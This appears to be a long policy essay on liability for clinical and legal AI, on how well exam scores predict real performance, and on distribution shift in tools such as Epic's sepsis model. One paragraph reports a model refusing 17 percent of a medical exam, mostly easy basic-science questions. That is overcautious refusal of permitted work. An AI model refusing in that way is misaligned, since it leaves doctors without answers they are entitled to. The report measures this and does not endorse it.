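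Whyte's reply doesn't answer the argument, because a patient with a missed diagnosis is no better off for having had a skilled listener. A better reply is that *f* depends on how review works. A reviewer who can only ask for a second look, or who sees only the cases where the AI is uncertain, will overturn fewer correct answers. The experiments with planted errors mostly measured how often people accept bad advice, so hospitals would need to measure *f* before deciding whether review by a doctor helps.

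### What physicians expect to happen to them

Fear of liability may make people avoid an AI tool, whereas the case for a licensed human assumes it makes them careful. For *It's still 100% on me*, a paper from November, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians about an imaginary AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians played a senior hospital doctor choosing a patient's dose, using a mock medical record that displayed several kinds of explanation.

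Physicians in a study by Mansi and colleagues wanted to use an imaginary AI tool in ways that would protect their patients, colleagues and hospital as well as themselves. But they said that uncertainty about their own liability would lead them to avoid the tool's recommendations. The study concludes that developers should provide information that clarifies a doctor's legal position, in addition to explaining how the algorithm works. Malpractice cases depend on medical records, professional guidelines and expert testimony, so a doctor may care more about whether a dose agrees with a cardiology guideline than about which variables the model weighted. The study had only 19 participants and did not test a real tool, so it shows what some physicians fear but does not measure how often courts would blame them.

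An experiment on potential jurors suggests that the fear is reasonable. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the description mentioned no AI, 56 percent sided with the patient. The share was 50 percent when an AI tool had also missed the bleed, and 73 percent when the tool had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. A doctor who overrides an AI warning therefore takes a legal risk, even though AI tools raise many false alarms and the doctor is there to overrule them.

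Following bad advice is risky too. An article in JAMA Health Forum, covered in Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?*, calls physicians' position "no-win" because employers expect them to rely on tools they can't see into while they remain fully accountable. A federal anti-discrimination rule also requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to the AMA, which opposed the liability proposal behind the rule. A large hospital can compare a tool's errors across groups of patients, but a doctor in a two-person practice has too few patients to do that.

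### Three kinds of lawsuit

An injured patient or client can bring different claims against the professional, the organisation and the developer.

| Claim | Usual defendant | What the injured person must prove | Difficulty when AI is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | Doctor or lawyer | The work fell below the standard of competent peers and caused the harm | Courts have few precedents on how far a professional may rely on AI |
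| Negligence | Hospital or law firm | It was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring the tool | The evidence is in the organisation's internal records |
| Product liability | Developer | The design was defective or the warnings inadequate | The developer may argue that software isn't a "product" or that the professional should have caught the error |

Employers are usually also liable for their employees' negligence, but many hospital doctors are independent contractors, whose negligence the hospital may not have to pay for. A client who sues a lawyer for malpractice over a lost lawsuit must usually also show that a competent lawyer would have won it.

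Suppose an update causes an AI tool to recommend double the safe dose of a drug for patients with kidney failure. The hospital installs the update without testing it, and a doctor approves the dose. The patient may have a claim against the developer, the hospital, and the doctor. But in many states, a maker of drugs or medical devices can satisfy its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. Having a doctor answer for the decision can therefore make it easier for the developer to avoid blame.

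The four approaches differ in who would be sued first. For a cleared product, that is the named manufacturer. The Bressman proposal would shift liability towards developers as AI gained independence, while the Cicero bill would make the company liable but cap some damages. A performance test alone does not assign liability, so the ordinary rules apply. When a licensed human must approve everything, the first claim is for malpractice against the person who signed, and patients may find it hard to hold anyone else liable.

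### Why stricter FDA review can block a lawsuit

Whether a patient can sue a device maker also depends on how the device reached the market. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from, or add to, federal ones. A jury verdict can count as a state requirement because it in effect requires the maker to design or label the device differently.

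In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court considered a patient's claims over a pacemaker that had failed, leaving the patient in need of emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through the 510(k) route, deciding only that it was substantially equivalent to an older device. The Court let the claims go ahead because the FDA had not required any particular design, so a verdict against the design would not contradict the agency's decision. The Court noted that a 510(k) review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 hours for premarket approval.

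*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. This device had premarket approval, which meant that the FDA had examined its design and labelling in detail and the maker needed permission for changes affecting safety. The Court ruled eight to one that federal law blocked the patient's negligence and product liability claims, since a jury that demanded a safer design would be adding to the FDA's requirements. Patients can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty.

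Under the two rulings, people can still sue over most medical AI, because nearly all the devices on the FDA's list came through 510(k). The law is less settled for De Novo devices, because the special requirements the FDA sets for a new device type may be specific enough to block some claims. Neither ruling protects decision-support software that Congress has exempted from device rules.

If the FDA responded to the weak evidence behind many AI devices by requiring premarket approval, patients would get better-tested products but, under *Riegel*, lose most claims against the developers. Doctors would not share that protection and would probably become the main target of lawsuits. Congress could prevent this by letting patients sue developers over approved AI devices, but it has left *Riegel* in place for 18 years.

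### The AMA's liability brief

The AMA published its liability framework on October 29, 2026. According to Muoio, it divides responsibility for clinical AI's decisions, actions and failures. The AMA presents clear accountability as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation.

Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, had earlier complained to Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the physician "solely liable" for harm from AI tools. He wanted "shared liability", with responsibility falling on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the federation's emphasis on physicians. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or install AI badly, and pointed to developers as well.

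Ehrenfeld's test resembles a standard idea in the economics of law that the party who could have avoided an accident with the least effort or expense should bear its cost. In the kidney example, the developer could have tested the update on a few hundred written cases in an afternoon. The hospital could have delayed installing it. The doctor could have caught the error only by recalculating every dose, which would defeat the purpose of the tool. The developer should therefore bear most of the cost. If the tool had instead recommended penicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy written at the top of the record, the doctor could have avoided the harm in seconds.

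This rule is a good one, though the AMA's support for it is unsurprising, since doctors would pay less under it than under the federation's. Its main drawback is that patients may have to sue several defendants who blame one another. Utah's draft rule would avoid this by letting a patient recover everything from one defendant.

### Blame without control

A doctor who approves 200 AI-written prescription refills in an hour has 18 seconds for each. If one harms a patient, the doctor's signature is on it, although nobody could have reviewed it properly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a nominal human supervisor can absorb blame and so protect the company behind the technology.

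Defenders of human responsibility can reply that professionals are free to refuse. The owner of a practice can decline to use a tool, and a lawyer can decline to sign a brief. But a doctor employed by a hospital who insists on spending five minutes on each refill may lose their job, and the hospital, not the doctor, chose the workload.

A more promising answer is to make a professional responsible for the system rather than for every output. US medical laboratories already work this way. Each must have a qualified director who is responsible for the quality of its tests, but the director doesn't repeat every blood count. The director approves the methods, makes sure staff run samples with known results, and can stop a test that gives bad readings. A doctor could oversee an AI refill service in much the same way by limiting which drugs it handles, reviewing a sample of cases, and switching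 it off when errors rise.

Relying on a licensed medical director only works if the director has real authority and something to lose. The director in the Cicero bill isn't automatically liable for the AI's actions, and could end up contributing little more than a doctor's name. The director would also have to rely on measured performance, and rare errors are hard to detect in small samples.

In individual cases, courts could ask whether the professional had the time, information and authority to change the result. This is much easier to establish than it used to be, because software records how long each review lasted and what was on the screen. The hospital should pay if the records show 18 seconds per refill on a schedule it set, and the doctor should pay if they show that he or she had ten minutes and a clear allergy warning. A doctor in solo practice has no employer to share the cost,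 so the developer or the doctor's own insurer would have to cover errors that no reasonable review could have caught.

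## Whether exam scores predict professional work

A hospital choosing an AI system wants to know how often doctors will have to correct it. Exam scores are the evidence the hospital is most likely to find, and Bergman's licensing proposal would require them. Requiring them is worthwhile only if systems that do well on an exam also do well at the job.

### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in about the top 10 percent of test takers. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) describe in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* how they tested the model on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most states have adopted. Half of the exam's 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half from six essays and two longer exercises in which the candidate writes something like a memo from a file of documents.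 GPT-4 scored 157 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 297. States set their pass marks between 260 and 273.

There is little doubt that GPT-4 passed. It got 75.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with about 68 percent for the average student. The written score is less certain, because two of the researchers marked the answers themselves, using good answers that states had published instead of the official marking guide. But GPT-4 needed only 113 points on the written half to reach 270, the most common pass mark, so it would have passed even if they had given it 27 points too many.

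The percentile was much less reliable. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles. The figure came from a footnote in a draft of the paper and relied on a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, so GPT-4 was ranked against an unusually weak group. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, worked out where the model would stand in three other groups.

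| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from another Illinois chart. For first-time candidates, Martínez had to estimate the spread of scores, assuming that they follow a bell curve. If μ is the average score, *x* is the pass mark and *z* is the pass mark's position on a standard bell curve, which follows from the share of candidates who fail, then the standard deviation is

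σ = (*x* − μ)/*z*

First-time candidates averaged 287.6. GPT-4's 62nd-percentile rank implies a standard deviation of about 34 points, which would put about 30 percent of them below the passing score of 270. Among the 70 percent who passed, about 46 percent then scored below GPT-4, or (0.62 − 0.30)/0.70. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group, but the 45th in its table fits the method better.

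Katz and Bommarito told Reuters, for *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), that they stood by the 90th-percentile figure. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither point addresses the people retaking the exam in February. Martínez has the stronger argument, and clients should care most about the comparison with people who passed, since they can hire only lawyers who passed.

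The score also depended on how researchers posed the questions. When Martínez gave GPT-4 each multiple-choice question with almost no instructions, it got 70.9 percent right. With worked examples and a better prompt, it got 79.5 percent. Among people who passed, those scores rank at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on the multiple-choice half of the exam.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer models score close to the maximum on multiple-choice law questions. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) reports a test on 200 practice questions, apparently the same set that GPT-4 took. ChatGPT 5.2 got 187 right, Gemini 3 Pro 184 and Claude Opus 4.5 177. Descrybe's own product, which it was launching that day, got all 200. The company acknowledges that any of the systems may have seen the questions in training. The most useful finding for lawyers is that 49 of the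 general models' 52 wrong answers came with assertive, well-organised reasoning that gave no sign of doubt.

Written exams separate the models much more clearly. In India, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scorers on multiple-choice law exams but trailed strong human candidates on most written papers, according to *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025). Claude Opus 5 scored 76 out of 100 on the German public law cases in *GPBam* (2026), which require a complete legal opinion, while the median for 32 models was 30. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) found that five models reached the threshold for Taiwan's bar exam, but none reached the one for the judges' and prosecutors' exam, which weights the same questions differently. AI models graded those essays, so these results are less reliable than they would be with trained examiners.

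Professors at the University of Maryland avoid that weakness by giving models the same exams as their students and grading all the answers on the same curve. In *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s*, Blair-Stanek, Gifford and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 earned grades from A+ to B. In *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, Blair-Stanek and Tobin (2026) found that GPT-5.5 did no better overall, with grades from A+ to B+. They warn that this result may be noise because there were so few exams. Grades this high also leave little room for improvement.

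AI models also score close to the ceiling on medical exams. The usual test is MedQA, whose 1,273 questions follow the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 96.0 percent for GPT-5 and 95.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 was right on 96.6 percent of the questions it answered, but it refused 17 percent of the test, and its score falls to 79.7 percent if refusals count as errors. Most of the refused questions were about basic science, and many were easy for the other models. A hospital would need both figures, because a doctor who asks about a drug's mechanism may act on a wrong answer but has to look elsewhere after a refusal.

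The models still have room to improve on harder questions. On a set modelled on specialist board exams, the same four models got between 50 and 58 percent right. Fable 5's score rose to 66 percent when Okonkwo and colleagues excluded the questions it refused to answer.

In July 2026, ten jurisdictions gave the NextGen bar exam in place of the older one, which NCBE is phasing out over two years (NCBE, 2026). The new exam gives more weight to skills such as legal research and advising clients, so scores on the old one will become less relevant to how states license lawyers.

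### Do these exams predict how people practise?

Doctors' licensing exam scores modestly predict their patients' outcomes. *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes of Patient Care* (Norcini, Grabovsky and colleagues, 2024) compares doctors treating patients with similar conditions, such as heart failure and pneumonia, across nearly 197,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania. Patients had about 5.5 percent lower odds of dying in hospital for each standard deviation increase in their doctor's average exam score. If 50 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise die, that is about three fewer deaths.

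*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared newly trained hospital doctors' scores on the specialist certification exam, which doctors take after residency, with the ratings their supervisors gave them at the end of residency. Medicare patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the exam were 8 percent less likely to die within a week of admission than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. The supervisors' ratings did not predict deaths.

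Supervisors' overall impressions of young doctors were less informative than an exam. This should worry anyone designing a supervised period for AI, because the licensing proposals rely on supervisors to catch what the exams miss. Supervisors may do better if they check individual cases for specific errors, but a licensing board would have to test that.

Written exams also miss abilities that matter to patients. Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 Canadian doctors who had taken a clinical skills exam with actors as patients. Those who scored low on communication later drew more complaints to medical regulators. The United States dropped its live clinical skills exam in 2021, so passing every remaining part of the US licensing exam does not show that a model can talk to a patient.

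The evidence for the bar exam is weaker. *Putting the Bar Exam to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2023) matched the scores of new Nevada lawyers with ratings of their work by supervisors, other lawyers and judges. Neither the multiple-choice nor the essay scores had much relationship with the ratings. *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) studied four states that had let some law graduates practise without the exam and then ended the exemption in the 1980s. For their first ten years, lawyers who had skipped the exam received public sanctions about as often as those who had passed it, and a modest gap appeared later. But boards often punish lawyers for neglecting clients or taking their money, which an exam on subjects such as contract law would not predict.

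All these studies probably understate the value of the exams, because they can follow only people who passed. Someone who scored far below the pass mark might have been a dangerous doctor, but no hospital has records of that person's patients. The Nevada ratings are also subjective. If supervisors rate lawyers as inaccurately as they seem to rate residents, a real relationship between exam scores and job performance would be hidden.

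Even a strong relationship between doctors' exam scores and the quality of their work wouldn't carry over to AI, because a model can earn the same score without the other abilities that usually come with it in people.

### Leaked questions

The exam questions may have been in a model's training data, because MedQA and similar question sets have been on the internet for years. Katz and colleagues had OpenAI check GPT-4's training data for the bar questions, and OpenAI reported finding none. That is some reassurance, though OpenAI was checking its own product.

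Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, looked for signs of leakage without access to training data. They showed twelve models only the answer options from medical questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. Given four heart drugs, for instance, a model would have to produce the particular case that went with them. The best models succeeded on about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest on 9 percent. Some of these successes may be good guesses, since an unusual set of options can reveal the topic.

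Leakage, if it occurred, explains little of the models' multiple-choice scores. The models averaged 7.4 percentage points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. These were a quarter of the questions, so the advantage added about 2 points to the total score. When the researchers removed the answer options, the advantage nearly doubled, to 14.5 points, so familiarity matters more when a model has to produce the answer itself.

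A model may have seen a question that it can't reconstruct, so the true effect could be larger. The models also scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on MedBullets, a newer set of clinical cases, than on MedQA, but the newer cases may be harder. Leakage therefore remains possible in current models, but it is a poor explanation for scores above 90 percent.

### Clues in the answer options

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models guess answers from the way the options look, as students sometimes do. They took MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". A model that had worked out the right treatment should choose the new option, because that treatment was no longer listed. A clinician checked the altered questions, and 68 remained in the test.

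Every model did worse. Llama 3.3 fell from about 81 percent to 43 percent, GPT-4o lost 37 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 26. The two models trained to reason step by step lost less. o3-mini fell 16 points and DeepSeek-R1 fell 9, or six of the 68 questions.

The test is clever but probably exaggerates the problem. Exam questions ask for the best option available, so when the best one is removed, the second best may still look reasonable. People also find "none of the above" questions hard, and Bedi and colleagues did not give the altered test to doctors for comparison. Still, their results show that a score of 80 percent can depend heavily on the format.

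Current models still rely on the answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from 2,576 questions and had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, compare each free-text answer with the official one. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 percent to 50.9 percent. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from about 90 percent to about 66 percent, judging by the accuracy and cost figures in the paper. Accuracy fell most for Google's two MedGemma models, which are built for medicine. *MRI-Eval* (2026) found a similar drop on questions about MRI scanning, where Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 96.6 to 61.1 percent.

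Part of this drop is unfair to the models. If a question asks which finding is most likely and the official answer is fever, a model that answers "raised heart rate" may be right about the patient and still get no credit. Doctors would lose marks in the same way, and neither paper's main comparison shows how many they would lose. But doctors don't have four options to choose from when they see a patient, so the lower scores are probably closer to what a doctor using the model would experience.

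### Facts that the question supplies

Weak construct validity is the most serious of the three problems, because neither keeping the questions secret nor improving their format would fix it. Exam questions come with the relevant facts already chosen, and choosing them is a large part of a doctor's work.

In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models in patient interaction tasks*, Johri and colleagues (2025) turned written cases into conversations between GPT-4 and another AI program, which played the patient and revealed facts only when asked. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82 percent with the full written case to about 63 percent in conversation, even though it could still choose from four diagnoses.

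Lawyers have found the same weakness in much newer systems. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, built conversations from 65 court cases in which someone without a licence had given legal advice. Four attorneys each reviewed ten chatbot transcripts in their own field (immigration, foreclosure or personal injury). They were more concerned that chatbots gave advice without asking for essential facts than that they invented citations. Some of the immigration advice would have made people more visible to the officials trying to deport them. The chatbots also sometimes asked for sensitive information they didn't need.

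Forty transcripts are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that models that can pass a bar exam may still handle an interview badly.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford, reports the clearest test of what happens when real people supply the facts. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a young man gets a sudden, terrible headache on a night out. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom, had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

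The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9 percent | 56.3 percent |
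| People with a chatbot | At most 34.5 percent | At most 44.2 percent |
| Control group | About 47 percent | About the same as people with a chatbot |

People with a chatbot were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and no better at deciding where to go for help. The transcripts help explain why. Many participants left out important symptoms, and the models often didn't ask for them. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but usually alongside wrong ones, and participants often failed to pick the right one. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described much the same symptoms of a brain bleed, a chatbot told one to rest in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

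The participants weren't ill, so they may have tried less hard than someone with real chest pain. The models date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at asking questions, but nobody can tell how much better from their MedQA scores, because the older models also did well when they had the whole scenario. The team also replaced the human participants with an AI model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were poor predictors of which conversations would go wrong, which is a warning to regulators who hope to test chatbots without recruiting anyone.

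Medical training doesn't guarantee that a user will benefit from AI either. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual references. Those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent on difficult written cases, against 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had only their usual references.

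Some physicians in that trial used GPT-4 much like a search engine, and working with it differently may help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had clinicians and a modified GPT model form separate opinions, and then the model set out where they agreed and disagreed. These clinicians scored 82 to 85 percent, depending on who went first, compared with 75 percent for those using ordinary references. A model's score on an exam it takes alone would be the same whether clinicians used it like a search engine or compared opinions with it.

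### A trial in breast screening

The MASAI trial tested AI in routine breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists decided whom to call back.

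AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and cut the number of readings by 44 percent. False alarms were about as common with both methods. Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and may have been missed at the previous one.

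Gommers and colleagues published that result in the Lancet in January 2026. Women screened with AI support had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 with double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. The trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval also allows for an increase.

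The trial is strong evidence for one way of using one system in one country's screening programme, but it has not yet shown whether fewer women die. It differs greatly from the mammography experiment with planted errors, because the AI in the trial was usually right.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs low-cost primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. It worked with OpenAI to build AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. The tool displays green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians must look at red alerts but can then do as they think best.

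*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without an AI decision support tool, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. That group also made 32 percent fewer errors in history-taking. The tool did not interact with patients, but it prompted clinicians to record, and presumably to ask about, things they had left out.

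The physicians judged records rather than the visits, so some of the improvement may be better notes. Patients did not clearly do better. At follow-up, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough recover whatever care they get, so a study would need many more patients to detect a benefit. OpenAI also helped run the study, which tested its own model.

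The tool helped only after Penda had worked to get clinicians to use it. Managers tracked how often clinicians ended a visit with a red alert still showing, and colleagues coached those who ignored alerts. Without that effort, the same model with the same exam score might have made very little difference.

### Trials of legal work

Researchers have mostly tested legal AI on law students doing realistic assignments. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2023), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned students to do four tasks with or without GPT-4, shortly after it had passed the bar exam. Using GPT-4 saved students between 12 percent of their time on a client memo and 32 percent on a contract, but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

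A second trial used stronger tools. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), 127 students completed six assignments, including a research memo, a motion and a non-disclosure agreement. Students used o1-preview (an early OpenAI reasoning model), a legal research product called Vincent AI, or no AI. Quality rose significantly in four of the six assignments. Productivity, which combined quality with speed, also rose. The significant gains in productivity ranged from 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview and from 38 to 115 percent with Vincent AI.

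The reasoning model produced deeper analysis but also more invented material. Work done with Vincent AI, which looks up real legal sources before answering, contained about as little invented material as work done without AI. A multiple-choice exam would not have shown this difference, because candidates don't have to cite cases.

The participants were students, who may gain more from AI than experienced lawyers do. Their assignments had clear instructions and no actual client. Escher and colleagues cite less encouraging research on people without lawyers, in which litigants who drafted court documents with AI had worse results. Those litigants may already have had weaker cases, so the comparison can't show that AI caused the worse results.

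### Where exams and trials agree and where they clash

Exam and trial results agree best when the exam closely resembles the job. Developers can test mammography software on stored mammograms, which is much the same task the software performs in a clinic. Legal drafting tests also resemble the job when the lawyer already has the full file. Models' exam results improved between GPT-4 and o1-preview, and the quality of students' work with them seemed to improve too, although the two trials used different assignments.

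Exam scores predict professional work least well when somebody has to gather the facts. In the Oxford experiment, the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when given a complete scenario, but people using the models did so about a third of the time. Rubric-graded tests such as HealthBench don't solve this problem either.

Trials also measure how much a model adds to what people already do, which an exam of the model can't. Suppose that, in the same set of visits, a clinician would mishandle 10 percent and a model would mishandle 5 percent. Patients gain a great deal if the model corrects errors the clinician would have made, but much less if it makes its mistakes on the same difficult cases and the clinician ignores half its good advice. Penda's 16 percent reduction in diagnostic errors is valuable, but nobody could have predicted it from GPT-4o's exam scores.

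Exams are more useful for ruling systems out. A model that fails basic questions about drug doses shouldn't advise patients, and testing for this costs a few dollars. But the usual pass marks now exclude few models. All fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested beat the 60 percent pass mark they used for MedQA, including Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Today's leading models would probably also reach the median human score that Bergman would require, so he would have to rely almost entirely on his supervised period to tell good systems from bad ones.

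Researchers could measure how well an exam predicts AI performance as they did for doctors, by collecting exam scores and work results for many systems and checking whether those with higher scores do better work. The Oxford experiment included three models and the Kenyan study one, too few to estimate a relationship. If a regulator required every developer to run the same exam and the same supervised trial, it would have enough data within a few years to decide whether to keep the exam.

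## Whether performance carries over to new places, later dates and new versions

A regulator that ran the same trial on every AI system would learn how each version did at certain clinics in certain months. A hospital in Ohio can't tell from the Swedish screening trial how well the same software would read its mammograms, and the Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. The usual check is external validation, which means testing a system on data from a place or period other than the one its developer used. It is harder to pass than internal validation, in which developers test the system on data set aside from some of their own patients.

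*Validation is not enough* (2026) points out that even a good external result only estimates performance under conditions like those in the test data, and hospitals keep changing their workflows, record systems and treatments after they install the software.

### How cases can shift

A tool uses inputs *x*, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, to predict *y*, such as whether the patient has an infection. A distribution shift can change the mix of cases, P(*x*), while the relationship between *x* and *y* stays the same. A hospital that opens a cancer centre will see more patients with abnormal blood counts, and a tool trained on few such patients may make poor predictions for them.

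The condition can also become more or less common, as flu does each season, which changes P(*y*) even if sick patients look much as they did before. The most damaging change is usually in the relation between signs and outcome, P(*y* | *x*), because what the tool learned is then wrong. For example, a new treatment might make a once-dangerous test result harmless.

Real changes often combine these. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (2026) gives new laboratory instruments as an example of a change in a tool's inputs, but an instrument that reads slightly high also changes what a given reading means.

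A change in how common a condition is can make a tool's alarms unreliable even if the tool works exactly as before. Suppose a tool flags 90 percent of people with the condition (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of those without it (its specificity). Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | 10 percent have the condition | 2 percent have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
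| Correct alarms | 90 | 18 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90/180 = 50 percent | 18/116 = about 16 percent |

In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of patients with the condition, the share of alarms that are right is

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

Nurses at the second hospital would get five false alarms for every correct one and might start ignoring the alarms. An auditor who measured only sensitivity and specificity would not detect this problem. But the absence of an alarm is more reliable there, because the tool misses 2 of the 884 patients it doesn't flag, compared with 10 of 820 at the first hospital.

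### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems had 42 percent of the US acute care market for electronic health records in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. In 2018 it released a model that uses those records to predict sepsis. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

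Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. Epic reported an AUROC range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

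The best-known independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It raised an alert in 18 percent of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67 percent). By these counts, about 12 percent of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis.

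Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A model that predicts which patients a hospital will bill for sepsis may not predict who is about to become ill.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, and that hospitals should tune the threshold to whoever receives the alerts. This is a weak defence, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing more patients with sepsis, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic's better point was that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. But staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of them.

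Some of the model's accuracy may also have come from doctors' own judgment. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers suspected the model's health data encoded clinicians' own suspicions. Such a model can look accurate while giving doctors little new information. It may also do worse at a hospital where doctors prescribe differently.

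Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports independent AUROCs for the first version ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The meta-analysis pooled them at 0.65. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

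### Would FDA review have caught the problem?

Epic's model spread without FDA authorisation. The FDA didn't authorise any AI tool for predicting sepsis until April 2024, when it approved Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route, MedTech Dive reported. In 2022 the agency had said that software giving a risk score for a condition should count as a medical device. Its January 2026 guidance on decision support lists software that raises a sepsis alarm as an example of a device, because FDA reviewers reason that such an alarm supports a time-critical decision. In April 2026 the agency cleared a rival tool from Bayesian Health through the 510(k) route, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

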